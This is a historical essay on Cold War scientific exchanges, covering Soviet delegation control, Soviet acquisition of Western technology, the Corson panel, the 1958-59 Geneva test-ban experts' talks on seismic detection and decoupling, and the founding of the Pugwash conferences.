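Soviet scientists allowed abroad usually travelled in groups that the authorities had chosen. Tourist groups had an official leader and, by the 1980s, an "ideological group" of four to six party members who gave speeches and answered awkward questions. Scientific delegations were less elaborate but also had official companions and positions agreed in advance.

Pugwash invited scientists as individuals. According to Scientific Russia, participants never claimed to represent a country. Yet the Soviet group at the first conference, in 1957, included Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Academy's presidium, alongside Alexander Topchiev, Dmitry Skobeltsyn and Alexander Kuzin. The presidium and the party supervised the Soviet participants. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, the positions they took on general disarmament and ending nuclear tests fully matched the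 party's instructions.

Members of a group also had reason to watch one another. Two or three of the Soviet participants in the university exchange were clearly KGB agents. In December 1963 another participant, apparently afraid of what his colleagues were reporting home, decided to defect and then attempted suicide. He returned home voluntarily the following April.

### Could such delegates be of any use?

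One view, which has considerable merit when applied to public statements, is that this selection made Soviet delegates worthless as independent voices. The 1960 delegation repeated party positions, and a scientist who had seen what happened to Grin or Polikanov was unlikely to depart from his instructions in front of an interpreter. Sakharov made a related criticism from inside the country. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, reads his letters of 1975 and 1982 as attacks on Soviet science diplomacy and on the limits of the dialogue at Pugwash. He wrote the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never arrived.

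Contact with these delegates still had some value. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Topchiev thanked him privately over the Moscow congress, which suggests that a loyal official could hold views he did not express in the meeting. Lüscher, in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, describes the early Soviet participants as having overlapping loyalties, including loyalty to fellow scientists. A delegate with fixed instructions on disarmament could also follow a technical argument about seismographs and take it home.

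A more favourable view is that selection ensured that the people who came had access to the leadership. This is plausible for Pugwash, where Topchiev and Pavlichenko held positions at the top of the Academy. It is much less convincing for the university exchange, because the ministry that chose the participants had little authority in the Soviet government. The screening tested reliability, and reliable scientists did not necessarily have powerful friends. Even well-connected delegates had a reason to report what their superiors wanted to hear, since they hoped to travel again.

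For arms control, the favourable view of the senior delegates is probably closer to the truth. Western scientists who wanted to reach Soviet policymakers needed someone those policymakers trusted, and an independent delegate would have been little help if nobody in Moscow listened to him. The drawback was that specialists who knew more or had more original ideas often stayed at home.

The best evidence of how much the senior delegates achieved is in the archives. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, worked in the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and wrote that he had learned from them "something of the impact of Pugwash" on Soviet policy. His account appeared in ISSF, a forum for reviews of international history. Such files can show that an official received a delegate's report, but it is harder to establish whether the report changed the official's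 mind. Delegates' memoirs are weak evidence of this, because the delegates had every reason to believe their reports had influence.

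## Intelligence assessments: espionage through exchanges as a reason for limits

The most serious argument for restricting contact, much of it true, was that the Soviet Union used scientific exchanges for military gain. Soviet scientists had to report on their trips abroad, and American officials believed these reports helped to build weapons. In January 1982 Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, accused the Soviet Union of exploiting scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to strengthen its armed forces. His statement appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), alongside a speech in which Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner".

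### From an engineer's request to a stolen document

The best evidence comes from thousands of pages of Soviet files that Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's scientific branch, gave to French intelligence in 1981 and early 1982. The French code-named him Farewell and shared the material with Washington. The National Academies later called the Farewell papers an extraordinary opportunity to see how the Soviet government judged its own results, but warned that the officials who wrote them may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors.

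The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. The process began when weapons designers asked for particular Western documents or devices. The Military-Industrial Commission, a small group of top defence-industry officials that oversaw all Soviet weapons development, turned requests from twelve industries into a list of "requirements". It set aside money for these requirements and assigned them to collectors.

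In the early 1980s the Commission issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the collectors met about a third of them. It had roughly half a billion rubles a year to spend, which the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. It approved more than 200,000 rubles for documents on American ideas for missile defence.

The ministries then reported how much time and money each acquisition had saved. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of development. The Pentagon thought those five years probably represented more than a thousand man-years of research.

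Vetrov's branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers. The nearly 300 who were abroad typically posed as science attachés or trade officials, and sometimes as members of academic exchanges. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad but seemed to use academic cover less. The Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology mostly collected openly. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee turned to the intelligence services when open or legal means failed.

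A visitor could contribute to this effort without being a spy. The National Academy of Sciences advised readers to assume that officials had told almost all Soviet technical visitors to the United States what to look for. It also cited evidence that the quality of a traveller's report could affect his chances of going abroad again. A physicist who wanted to attend another conference abroad therefore had a reason to bring back useful information. This incentive is a strong argument for limiting contact in general, because background checks on individual visitors would not remove it.

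### What the government's assessments counted

The American government published its first assessment in April 1982, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reprinted it in an information packet that July. The assessment concluded that the Soviet bloc had obtained "vast amounts" of militarily significant technology and equipment. But it defined technology to include scientific knowledge, factory equipment and finished products, so the total is a poor measure of what scientists gave away.

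That May, Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, gave a Senate subcommittee a rough breakdown of the militarily useful acquisitions (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). He said Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 percent of them. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations, and only "a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges between scientists and students.

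The second assessment, the Pentagon's 1985 paper, was far more detailed. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a press report, quoted Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, as saying on the paper's release that the Soviet effort was "vastly greater" than people had believed. The Pentagon did not name the organisation that prepared the paper. But Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, telling the recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls and so had a reason to stress the losses, but the paper's figures on scientists don't suggest that they were the main problem.

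The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited the Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees with about a fifth of the requirements that collectors fully met in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They accounted for only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant, while the intelligence services and their East European partners were involved in about 90 percent.

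These shares probably understate what the Soviet Union gained from scientific contact, because they depend on who collected the information rather than where it came from. In the late 1970s Soviet officials identified at least 35 conferences as possible sources, on subjects such as radar, lasers and materials. The Pentagon listed the seven that the Soviets had found most useful, and the KGB or the GRU had collected the information at each one. Papers from these meetings therefore counted as intelligence successes, even if anyone attending could have taken them home.

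The gains from conferences were still modest. The Soviets estimated that material from the listed conferences saved about 100 man-years of research, less than a tenth of the savings the Pentagon attributed to the F-18 radar documents alone.

Open publications were a larger source. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviet Union acquired each year were unclassified. Reports from NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace and helped the Soviet Union develop a space shuttle very similar to the American one. Refusing visas to Soviet scientists would not have kept these reports from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon considered removing sensitive government information from public databases but acknowledged that this might hold back American research too.

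The Pentagon estimated, however, that about 76 percent of the most significant Soviet acquisitions had probably been classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted. Some of the largest losses came through trade. Smugglers and front companies helped the Soviet Union obtain more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, and the Western lead in that field shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

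### Engineers in one direction, historians in the other

Carlucci also complained that the exchanges were not reciprocal. Few of the Americans on the university exchange were scientists, but the Soviet ministry mainly nominated scientists and engineers. According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, 83 American historians went to the Soviet Union to study Russian history in the first seven years, while only 17 Soviet scholars went to the United States to study American history.

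Each government refused exchange scholars who wanted to study the subjects it most wanted to protect. The State Department turned down 47 of 457 Soviet nominees between 1958 and 1969, and 17 of about 250 after that. The later refusals all concerned scientific fields closely tied to national security, and many involved work for which even an American would have needed a security clearance. The Soviet government never protested. It refused Americans who wanted to study the Communist Party, Soviet foreign policy or, often, the Soviet economy. Between 1958 and 1969 it rejected five of the twelve Americans who proposed economic topics, while the American organisers found places for all 26 Soviet economists with similar interests.

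The two sides sometimes bargained over nuclear physicists. In 1961 the Soviet ministry rejected an American nuclear physicist and then nominated two of its own. The American committee offered to take both if the ministry would accept an American the following year. The ministry did not reply, so the committee rejected both men. The next year the ministry placed every American nominee.

Carlucci was right that the Soviet Union had more to gain technically from the exchange. But the imbalance was partly the Americans' own choice, since their universities wanted specialists who knew Russia firsthand. The US government also needed these specialists, although their value is hard to compare with that of a radar design.

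### The Corson panel

In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences asked Dale Corson's panel to work out how much harm open scientific communication did to national security and what controls made sense. The CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and an interagency committee on technology transfer gave the panel secret briefings. Six members with the highest clearances then met intelligence officials twice more and reported back to the full panel.

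In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, an unclassified version of that report, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) found that visitors from the Soviet bloc had abused their status in several ways. Some worked outside their agreed subject, some spent a suspicious amount of time in the library, and some tried to get around limits on where they could go. The most serious cases involved plainly illegal acts, such as trying to look inside secure containers. There was no evidence that any of this caused significant harm. The six members remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses if judged by their time in the library.

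The whole panel blamed open science for "very little" of the loss but did not give a percentage. The intelligence agencies had only recently begun to collect the data systematically, and tracing a piece of information from an American laboratory to a Soviet weapon was extremely difficult. RAND, which wrote a background study on Soviet science for the panel, also had no time for new research and relied on its earlier work.

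In 1982 the panel wrote that none of the well-documented cases of significant loss involved open scientific communication. Three years later the Pentagon published a case that apparently did, in which the GRU used documents from an international radar conference to help develop a Soviet radar for detecting aircraft. The lack of evidence in 1982 was therefore not proof that nothing had happened. The radar case weakens the panel's claim about individual cases, but the Pentagon's other figures still support the panel's more important conclusion that science was a small part of the problem.

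The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met four conditions, according to the National Academy of Sciences:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
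- The United States was the only source, or any friendly countries that could also supply it had equally secure controls.

If research met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the government could write limited restrictions into its contracts. It could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project and ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. Methods for telling a nuclear test from an earthquake would probably have failed the last condition, because seismologists in many countries worked on the problem.

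### Unclassified meetings and the 1985 directive

By the time the panel reported, the government had begun to restrict meetings at which nobody planned to discuss secrets. In February 1980 officials told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from Communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a way of storing computer data in tiny magnetic regions. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, adds that in the same month the State Department told the organisers of a larger nuclear fusion meeting that it would deny visas to eight Soviet scientists.

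The worry about bubble memory had some basis. The Pentagon's 1985 paper lists it among Soviet acquisitions and gives its use as onboard memory for tactical missiles. But even if the conference could have helped the Soviets with this, an export licence was poorly suited to a scientific meeting. The law treated telling a foreigner certain technical facts as an export, so the organisers had to act as if they were shipping equipment.

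A larger dispute followed in 1982, when an international society for optical engineering met in San Diego. Only days before the meeting, Defense Department officials warned many speakers that their unclassified papers might violate export rules or the terms of their contracts. Visitors from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe attended, and the topics included infrared optics and laser communications. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Most of these were by government employees or described work the department had funded, so it could have reviewed them much earlier. The withdrawals also kept the papers from the Americans in the audience.

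President Reagan set the general rule for federally funded "fundamental research" in September 1985, the same month as the Pentagon's second assessment. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) defined the term as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work.

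The directive thus left out the middle category of unclassified but restricted research that the Corson panel had proposed. It made an exception for restrictions required by statute, so export-control law still applied. It also did not guarantee anyone a visa, so a Soviet scientist who was free to read an American paper might still be unable to discuss it with its author.

### Did Pugwash carry the same risks?

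Critics of Pugwash worried mainly about propaganda. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's internal security subcommittee published a critical analysis of the conferences. The basic objection was that Soviet participants represented their government while Western participants represented only themselves. The party's instructions for the 1960 Moscow conference confirm that this was largely true of what the Soviet delegates said formally.

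Rotblat took the danger seriously and responded by keeping Pugwash independent of official campaigns. For example, he opposed sending delegates to the Soviet government's disarmament congress. Pugwash meetings were also private, so they were a poor way to reach the Western public. Their published statements were more useful for propaganda, but Western participants could refuse to agree to them.

The risk of losing military technology was much smaller at an arms-control meeting than on a technical exchange. The National Academy of Sciences distinguished scientific theory and news of progress in a field, which researchers share in papers and conversation, from practical know-how, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory for a long time. Know-how was one of the intelligence agencies' main concerns, and a Pugwash participant could not learn how to manufacture microchips, for example,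 by discussing inspections in a conference room for a few days.

Some risk remained. According to the Pentagon, many of the known Soviet collectors at Western universities were also looking for scientists to recruit as agents, and arms-control meetings attracted Americans who had worked on weapons. In technical talks on a test ban, an expert who explained which explosions his instruments would miss also told a potential cheat which tests could be hidden. But the governments could not design a monitoring system together without discussing those gaps.

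The most damaging leak on missile defence in the Pentagon's list of spies came from James Harper, an American engineer who passed dozens of documents on possible missile-defence programmes and related subjects to Polish intelligence. He was active from 1971 to 1981, the decade in which the ABM Treaty was signed and took effect. He got the documents through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access to a contractor's files. No scientific meetings were involved, so tighter limits on Pugwash would not have stopped him.

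Deutch and colleagues reported that Americans on scientific exchanges had also given U.S. intelligence significant information about Soviet military technology. They found that information flowed much more evenly between the two sides when the participants were senior scientists, as they usually were at Pugwash. But the American system for collecting this information was less disciplined than the Soviet one. Scientists often filed their reports late, and some never filed them, even when a government contract required it.

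## The conference record: what experts agreed in Geneva in 1958

In 1958 the governments that kept their weapons scientists apart sent some of them to Geneva with orders to work together. The Conference of Experts held thirty sessions between 1 July and 21 August and agreed on a network to monitor a nuclear test ban. The following January, the American government announced that part of the seismology behind the network was wrong. Soviet, American and British scientists met again at the end of 1959 to resolve the problem, but they accused each other of bad faith.

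The fullest account is Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). They used the records of the negotiations and interviewed most of the American scientists who took part, but they name no Soviet scientist among their interviewees. Their view of Soviet motives is therefore partly guesswork.

### Who came, and with what orders

President Eisenhower proposed the meeting to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in a letter of 28 April 1958. The State Department sent it without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a standalone test ban. Khrushchev had dismissed technical talks as a way of delaying a ban, and most American policymakers were surprised when he accepted on 9 May. They had not worked out what they would do if the experts agreed.

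The West sent a single panel of seven from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The US government tried to balance the views of its three members. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a weapons laboratory in California, opposed a test ban, and Robert Bacher, a physicist, mildly favoured one. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the chairman, was supposed to be neutral. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, a physicist and a leading opponent of a ban, but gave up because so many people objected. The advisers included Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell who supported a ban and had just led a White House study of how to detect tests.

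The Eastern delegations came from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, an adviser to the Western panel, thought the Soviets had written the papers their three allies read out. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist and party member, led the Soviet team, which included Mikhail Sadovsky, a seismologist who had apparently worked for some time on the Soviet system for detecting foreign tests. As in 1955, the Soviet leadership had evidently let people who knew secrets travel.

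The Soviet team also included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein report that the other participants could see he was crucial in setting the Eastern position. The American delegation's only diplomats were junior advisers, because John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had told the scientists to treat the job as purely technical. Nobody told the scientists how small an explosion the network had to detect, although this depended on how much cheating the United States could tolerate. One of their few political instructions was that the network must cover mainland China. The United States did not recognise China's government, so they had to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming the country.

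### Two days on the agenda

According to TIME's *CONFERENCES*, the Soviet government threatened to boycott the talks just before they opened. Its delegates arrived in Geneva after the Western scientists and spent the first two days pressing the West to promise that tests would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western side replied that the meeting was technical and that governments would decide about tests. This position was awkward to defend in public because Moscow had announced that it was suspending its own tests, while the United States was in the middle of a large series.

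The Soviet delegates then asked for a day's delay, which Scoville took to mean that they needed instructions. Afterwards they accepted the Western position. The technical discussions began on 4 July.

### Four ways to notice an explosion

The experts first considered detection by sound. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, and they agreed that enough listening posts could detect a one-kiloton explosion at heights of 30 and perhaps 50 kilometres. Under the ocean, instruments could detect even small explosions from 10,000 kilometres away. But a meteor or a volcano can make a similar signal, so sound alone would not always show whether the source was a nuclear explosion.

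Radioactive debris can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, because only a nuclear explosion produces it. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days, but the estimate of its location would have a large error. An aircraft sent to the right area could collect a sample in two to five days and determine the place and time much more accurately.

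An explosion on or above the ground also gives off gamma rays, which cause a radio pulse that travels a long way. Lightning causes a radio pulse too, and the two are hard to tell apart beyond about 1,000 kilometres. The experts had only seismic waves for detecting deep underground tests, and Scoville called this method less discriminating than the others.

### When data changed minds

The Soviet delegates generally relied on simplified theory to argue that detection was easy, while the Americans used statistics from past tests to show that it was hard. Nikolai Semenov, a Soviet Nobel laureate, once amused the Western scientists by saying that the experimental evidence must be faulty because it contradicted his theories.

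The first real progress came on detecting explosions by sound waves. The Soviets had calculated how far away instruments could detect an explosion and put these distances into a draft of the conclusions. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of actual nuclear tests and found that the ranges were far shorter under practical conditions. The two sides argued at length over whether the analysis was valid, and the Soviets then accepted the Western draft with small changes. Scoville regarded this as the first sign that they would accept facts that hurt their position. He was not neutral, but his reading is plausible because the Soviets gave up something specific.

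The delegations argued for several weeks over whether to use aircraft to collect debris. The West wanted aircraft as well as ground posts, and the Soviets insisted that ground posts were enough. Fedorov asked for examples of explosions that aircraft had detected and ground stations had missed. Two scientists from the Defense Department cited a pair of small tests in Nevada, but said the main advantage of aircraft was speed. The Soviets delayed, apparently waiting for instructions from home, and the conference moved on.

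The Soviets eventually accepted the use of aircraft, including occasional flights over national territory. The country concerned would fly its own planes along routes set in advance, with foreign observers on board. Jacobson and Stein note that this was the only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval. The Soviets were clearly worried about spying, and debris samples could not ease that worry. The data probably made the Soviet technical case embarrassing to defend, and Moscow then made a political decision to give way.

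The Western experts also had embarrassing moments. One American claimed that his side had shielded an explosion's radio pulse, but had to admit under questioning that the bomb had been 75 feet underground. The Soviets never fully accepted that shielding would work, even after the Americans produced better evidence from a bomb on a tower. Scoville thought the Soviets had the stronger theoretical case on distinguishing explosions from lightning, though they offered no data to support it.

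Both sides also refused to say how well their own detection systems worked, or to disclose anything about their tests that the other might not already know. Fedorov once tried to show how good Soviet detection was by announcing that it had picked up 32 American explosions in the Pacific that year, and giving the time of each. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed to go off, so they concluded that he must have got his list some other way, perhaps from Soviet ships listening to American radio traffic.

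### Counting the stations

The size of the network depended on the need to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, particularly by first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be away from the source. An earthquake pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others, so a clear inward pull at even one station identifies the event as an earthquake. An outward push at only one or two stations could come from either, because those stations may be on a side where an earthquake also pushed outward.

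The experts agreed that at least five well-placed stations should record a signal strong enough to show the direction of the first motion. They expected this to identify 90 percent of earthquakes. First motion is usually faint, so the stations have to be close to the event, and a smaller explosion requires more of them.

Two young Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions anywhere in the world would take about 650 control posts. The Soviets had proposed 100 to 110, apparently spaced according to the range of sound waves, with ordinary seismic stations filling the gaps. The Western scientists would not rely on stations run entirely by the country under suspicion, because it could make a push look like a pull by switching a few wires on a seismograph. They estimated that the Soviet network by itself would identify only 5 percent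 of one-kiloton underground explosions, half of five-kiloton ones and 90 percent of 20-kiloton ones.

The Soviets had insisted on designing for one kiloton. The West now suggested five, which brought the two estimates much closer, with 160 to 170 posts on land by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet ones. Late in the conference the Soviets accepted the Western figure, which would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. This was a large concession from a government that let very few foreigners travel freely.

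William Penney, a British physicist, formally presented the five-kiloton plan on 5 August. Fisk suggested listing all three networks in the report with the strengths and limits of each, but Fedorov would only discuss a report that recommended one. Fisk tried hard to find out from Washington whether the five-kiloton network was an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. The two sides agreed on that network on 11 August, after informal meetings. Jacobson and Stein say nobody kept records of those meetings. The verbatim transcripts are excellent evidence of what each side argued, but they do not cover the bargaining that led the two sides to choose this plan.

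Even with this network, inspectors would have to visit 20 to 100 doubtful events a year. For possible explosions below five kilotons, the experts proposed checking a random selection. Without inspections, nobody could prove that even a large underground test had taken place, because the country responsible could always say it was an earthquake.

Proof of an underground test would be hard to get even with inspections. A team would look for new mine shafts, tunnels or signs of heavy traffic, and might then have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviets accepted the principle of inspection late in the conference, but the experts left the details vague, and the two governments later bargained for years over how many inspections to allow.

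### One explosion to go on

The experts based almost everything they said about detecting underground tests on one American explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. Its designers wanted to know whether they could test weapons without fallout, and they prepared it quickly, with few instruments. Seismologists volunteered to listen for it because the government had announced it in advance. Stations within about 650 miles detected it, as did two more distant ones, the farther of which was 2,350 miles away in Fairbanks, Alaska. The signal at Fairbanks was so faint that probably no one there would have noticed it without being told when to look. Investigators drilling for debris took more than two months to find any, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had exploded.

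Rainier still impressed the Soviets, who according to Scoville had little experience of telling explosions from earthquakes. He describes them as gradually accepting the Western view. Jacobson and Stein instead describe a compromise, in which the Soviets brought in theory and data from chemical explosions. They say the final text was considerably more optimistic than what the Americans had first presented, although still consistent with Rainier, which was a single measurement and so left room for optimism.

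Some of the confusion arose because seismologists in East and West had used different scales for seismic waves, and converting between them was hard. Specialists who meet regularly tend to resolve such problems in an afternoon or a few letters, so the long separation of the two groups probably made the work in Geneva harder.

### Hardtack II

A month after the conference ended, the United States began Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada that included several underground explosions. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, produced enough data for a proper analysis. Blanca went off on 30 October, the day before diplomats opened talks on a treaty based on the experts' report.

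The new data showed that Rainier had shaken the ground less than seismologists had thought. The nearby stations that had recorded it turned out to give unusually high readings, and the original analysis had ignored three others at similar distances that had recorded nothing. American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. The change was well within the margin of error of 0.4, but weak earthquakes are so common that even a small cut added many doubtful events. First motion was also fainter than expected. To read its direction reliably, a station needed a signal three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice as strong, as the experts had assumed.

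In January 1959 American scientists estimated that the network would leave at least ten times as many doubtful events as the experts had said. A review panel under Lloyd Berkner, a science administrator, soon put the number of doubtful events at about 1,500 a year for five kilotons and above. It also thought that existing technology could reduce this to 300 if each post had 100 seismometers instead of 10 and used clues besides first motion. In Geneva the Soviets had wanted to use other features of the signal, and the West had refused because only first motion had been proved to work. The Soviets may have been partly right, although they had not shown how to use those features.

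The first American scientists to analyse the new data had thought the changes too small to matter much. Some of the White House advisers who then approved the gloomier estimate later felt that they had been hasty. By one account Eisenhower was furious at the news, but he decided that the government had to publish it. Further tests might have resolved the uncertainty, but the United States had promised to stop testing for a year when the negotiations began. All the explosions had also been in the same kind of volcanic rock, and nobody knew whether the results would apply elsewhere. (Research published in 1962 made detection look easier again.)

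### The bomb in the cavity

Bethe had given a paper in Geneva arguing that setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity would not muffle it. After the conference, Teller asked colleagues in California to look for ways to evade the detection network. Their ideas included a container shaped like an eggshell and another that expanded like a lung. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, returned to the cavity idea. He calculated that if the cavity was big enough, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back without cracking, and the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of several hundred, an effect physicists call decoupling. The Americans later used a factor of 300, at which a 300-kiloton explosion would produce the seismic signal of a one-kiloton explosion.

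Latter presented the idea to Eisenhower's science advisers in January 1959. Bethe, one of the advisers, accepted that the theory was broadly right, although it undercut both his own paper and the treaty he wanted. The theory remained secret until October, partly because publishing it might teach the Soviet Union how to cheat. Jacobson and Stein point out that this secrecy distorted the American debate. Critics of the network argued publicly about the Hardtack data, although cavities worried them more, and supporters could not answer the objection about cavities because they had never heard it.

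### The talks of 1959

For ten months the Soviet government refused to discuss the new data because it regarded the experts' report as the agreed basis for a treaty. In November 1959 it relented and let the scientists meet again. Fisk, Fedorov and Penney led the three delegations, more or less as they had the year before, and Bethe, Brown and Sadovsky also returned. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Barth used the verbatim records to show how the meeting broke down.

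The Soviets first objected to the American instruments. The Americans had recorded the Hardtack explosions with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available, but its characteristics did not exactly match those in the 1958 report. The Soviets argued that its readings were therefore of little use in assessing the proposed network. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. He was right that the objection was legalistic, since it would have ruled out all the available evidence.

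The argument about magnitudes was more serious. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to drop two stations in southern California that gave unusually low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered the signals unreliable. Carl Romney, an American seismologist, insisted on using all the data. Each side then fitted its own formula for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

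- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ more as the explosion gets smaller. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and finally to 3,000.

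Excluding suspect readings is normal scientific practice, and Riznichenko gave reasons for his choices. But together his choices made detection look even easier than the experts had thought in 1958, before the new data. John Tukey, an American mathematician, told him that other statisticians would look at him in a very peculiar way. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked whichever earthquake scale gave the lowest readings. Fedorov complained that the discussion was turning into "horse-trading".

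The discussion of decoupling went no better. Fedorov at first refused to discuss it. When Latter and Bethe presented it anyway, one Soviet scientist concluded that a cavity would have almost no effect, and Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov then attacked Latter personally for writing a book with Teller against a test ban, and asked Fisk why such a man had come to Geneva. The question was fair to ask about Latter, but Bethe defended the same physics and wanted a ban as much as anyone on the American side.

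The meeting ended without agreement, and the scientists handed the dispute back to the diplomats. The Soviets accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the network. Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, wrote in 1962 that the Soviets had used specious arguments and then contrived technicalities. Barth, who is more careful, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no evidence in the records that the Soviets were insincere.

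### Secrecy, missing data or politics?

The mistake of 1958 was mainly due to missing data. Both sides were extrapolating from one explosion, Rainier, and more contact between scientists could not have given them a second to study. Fedorov said in 1959 that the Soviet Union had never tested underground. If that was true, he had no seismic records of such tests to hide, and the Americans were fairly open with their own records on this subject.

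Secrecy did more damage on other subjects. On 1 and 12 August 1958, while the experts were still in Geneva, the United States set off two very large explosions high above the Pacific. The experts' report still treated explosions at such heights as theoretical and recommended no method for detecting them. Secrecy about cavities also caused delays, because some of the scientists who might have found a flaw in the theory or a way around it could not work on it.

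Politics mattered most in 1959. Many of the same people attended the 1958 and 1959 meetings, and the scientists were about as free to talk to each other at both, so a lack of contact cannot explain why the first succeeded and the second failed. In 1958 the Soviets wanted an agreed report and made concessions to get one. By 1959 they had a report they liked, and Jacobson and Stein infer that their scientists were under orders not to sign anything that made detection look harder. The American scientists had no such orders, but they distrusted the Soviets and chose to be conservative wherever the data were unclear.

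Because of the quarrel, the American government did not want another joint technical group. When it had better seismic data to present in 1962, it told the conference so and sent scientists to Geneva to brief the other delegations informally.

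## Letters and meeting records: Pugwash, inspections and the 1963 test ban

After the quarrel of 1959, scientists from both sides kept meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences. In September 1962 six of them made a proposal there about detecting underground tests, and by December the Soviet government had brought it into the official talks. The talks then stalled over how many times a year foreigners could inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. Letters between the leaders and accounts of private meetings show that the two governments disagreed about which numbers they had already offered each other.

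### How Pugwash began and worked

The conferences grew out of a manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, wrote in 1955. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died. Russell wanted signatories from the political left and right, but only one of the eleven, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from a Communist country. Rotblat, who also signed, chaired the London press conference on 9 July at which Russell read out the text. The signatories called on scientists to hold a conference about the danger.

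Within days Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio businessman, offered to pay for a conference at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. The organisers did not take him very seriously, because the Indian prime minister had offered to host them in New Delhi. They cancelled the Indian meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956, then went back to Eaton. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash. The organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists three Soviet participants, while Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four. The fourth was probably Pavlichenko, an official of the Academy.

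Eaton kept supporting the conferences in their early years. He also campaigned openly for better relations with Moscow, and in 1960 he accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. The organisers already faced accusations that they were Soviet dupes, so his patronage embarrassed them. They broke with him and found money elsewhere.

A committee of five ran the Pugwash conferences and decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Participants spoke for themselves, and reporters did not attend. In December 1957 the committee spent two days arguing about what the meetings were for. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, wanted small meetings aimed at influencing governments. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, preferred somewhat larger ones where scientists could clarify their thinking. They agreed to alternate between the two kinds.

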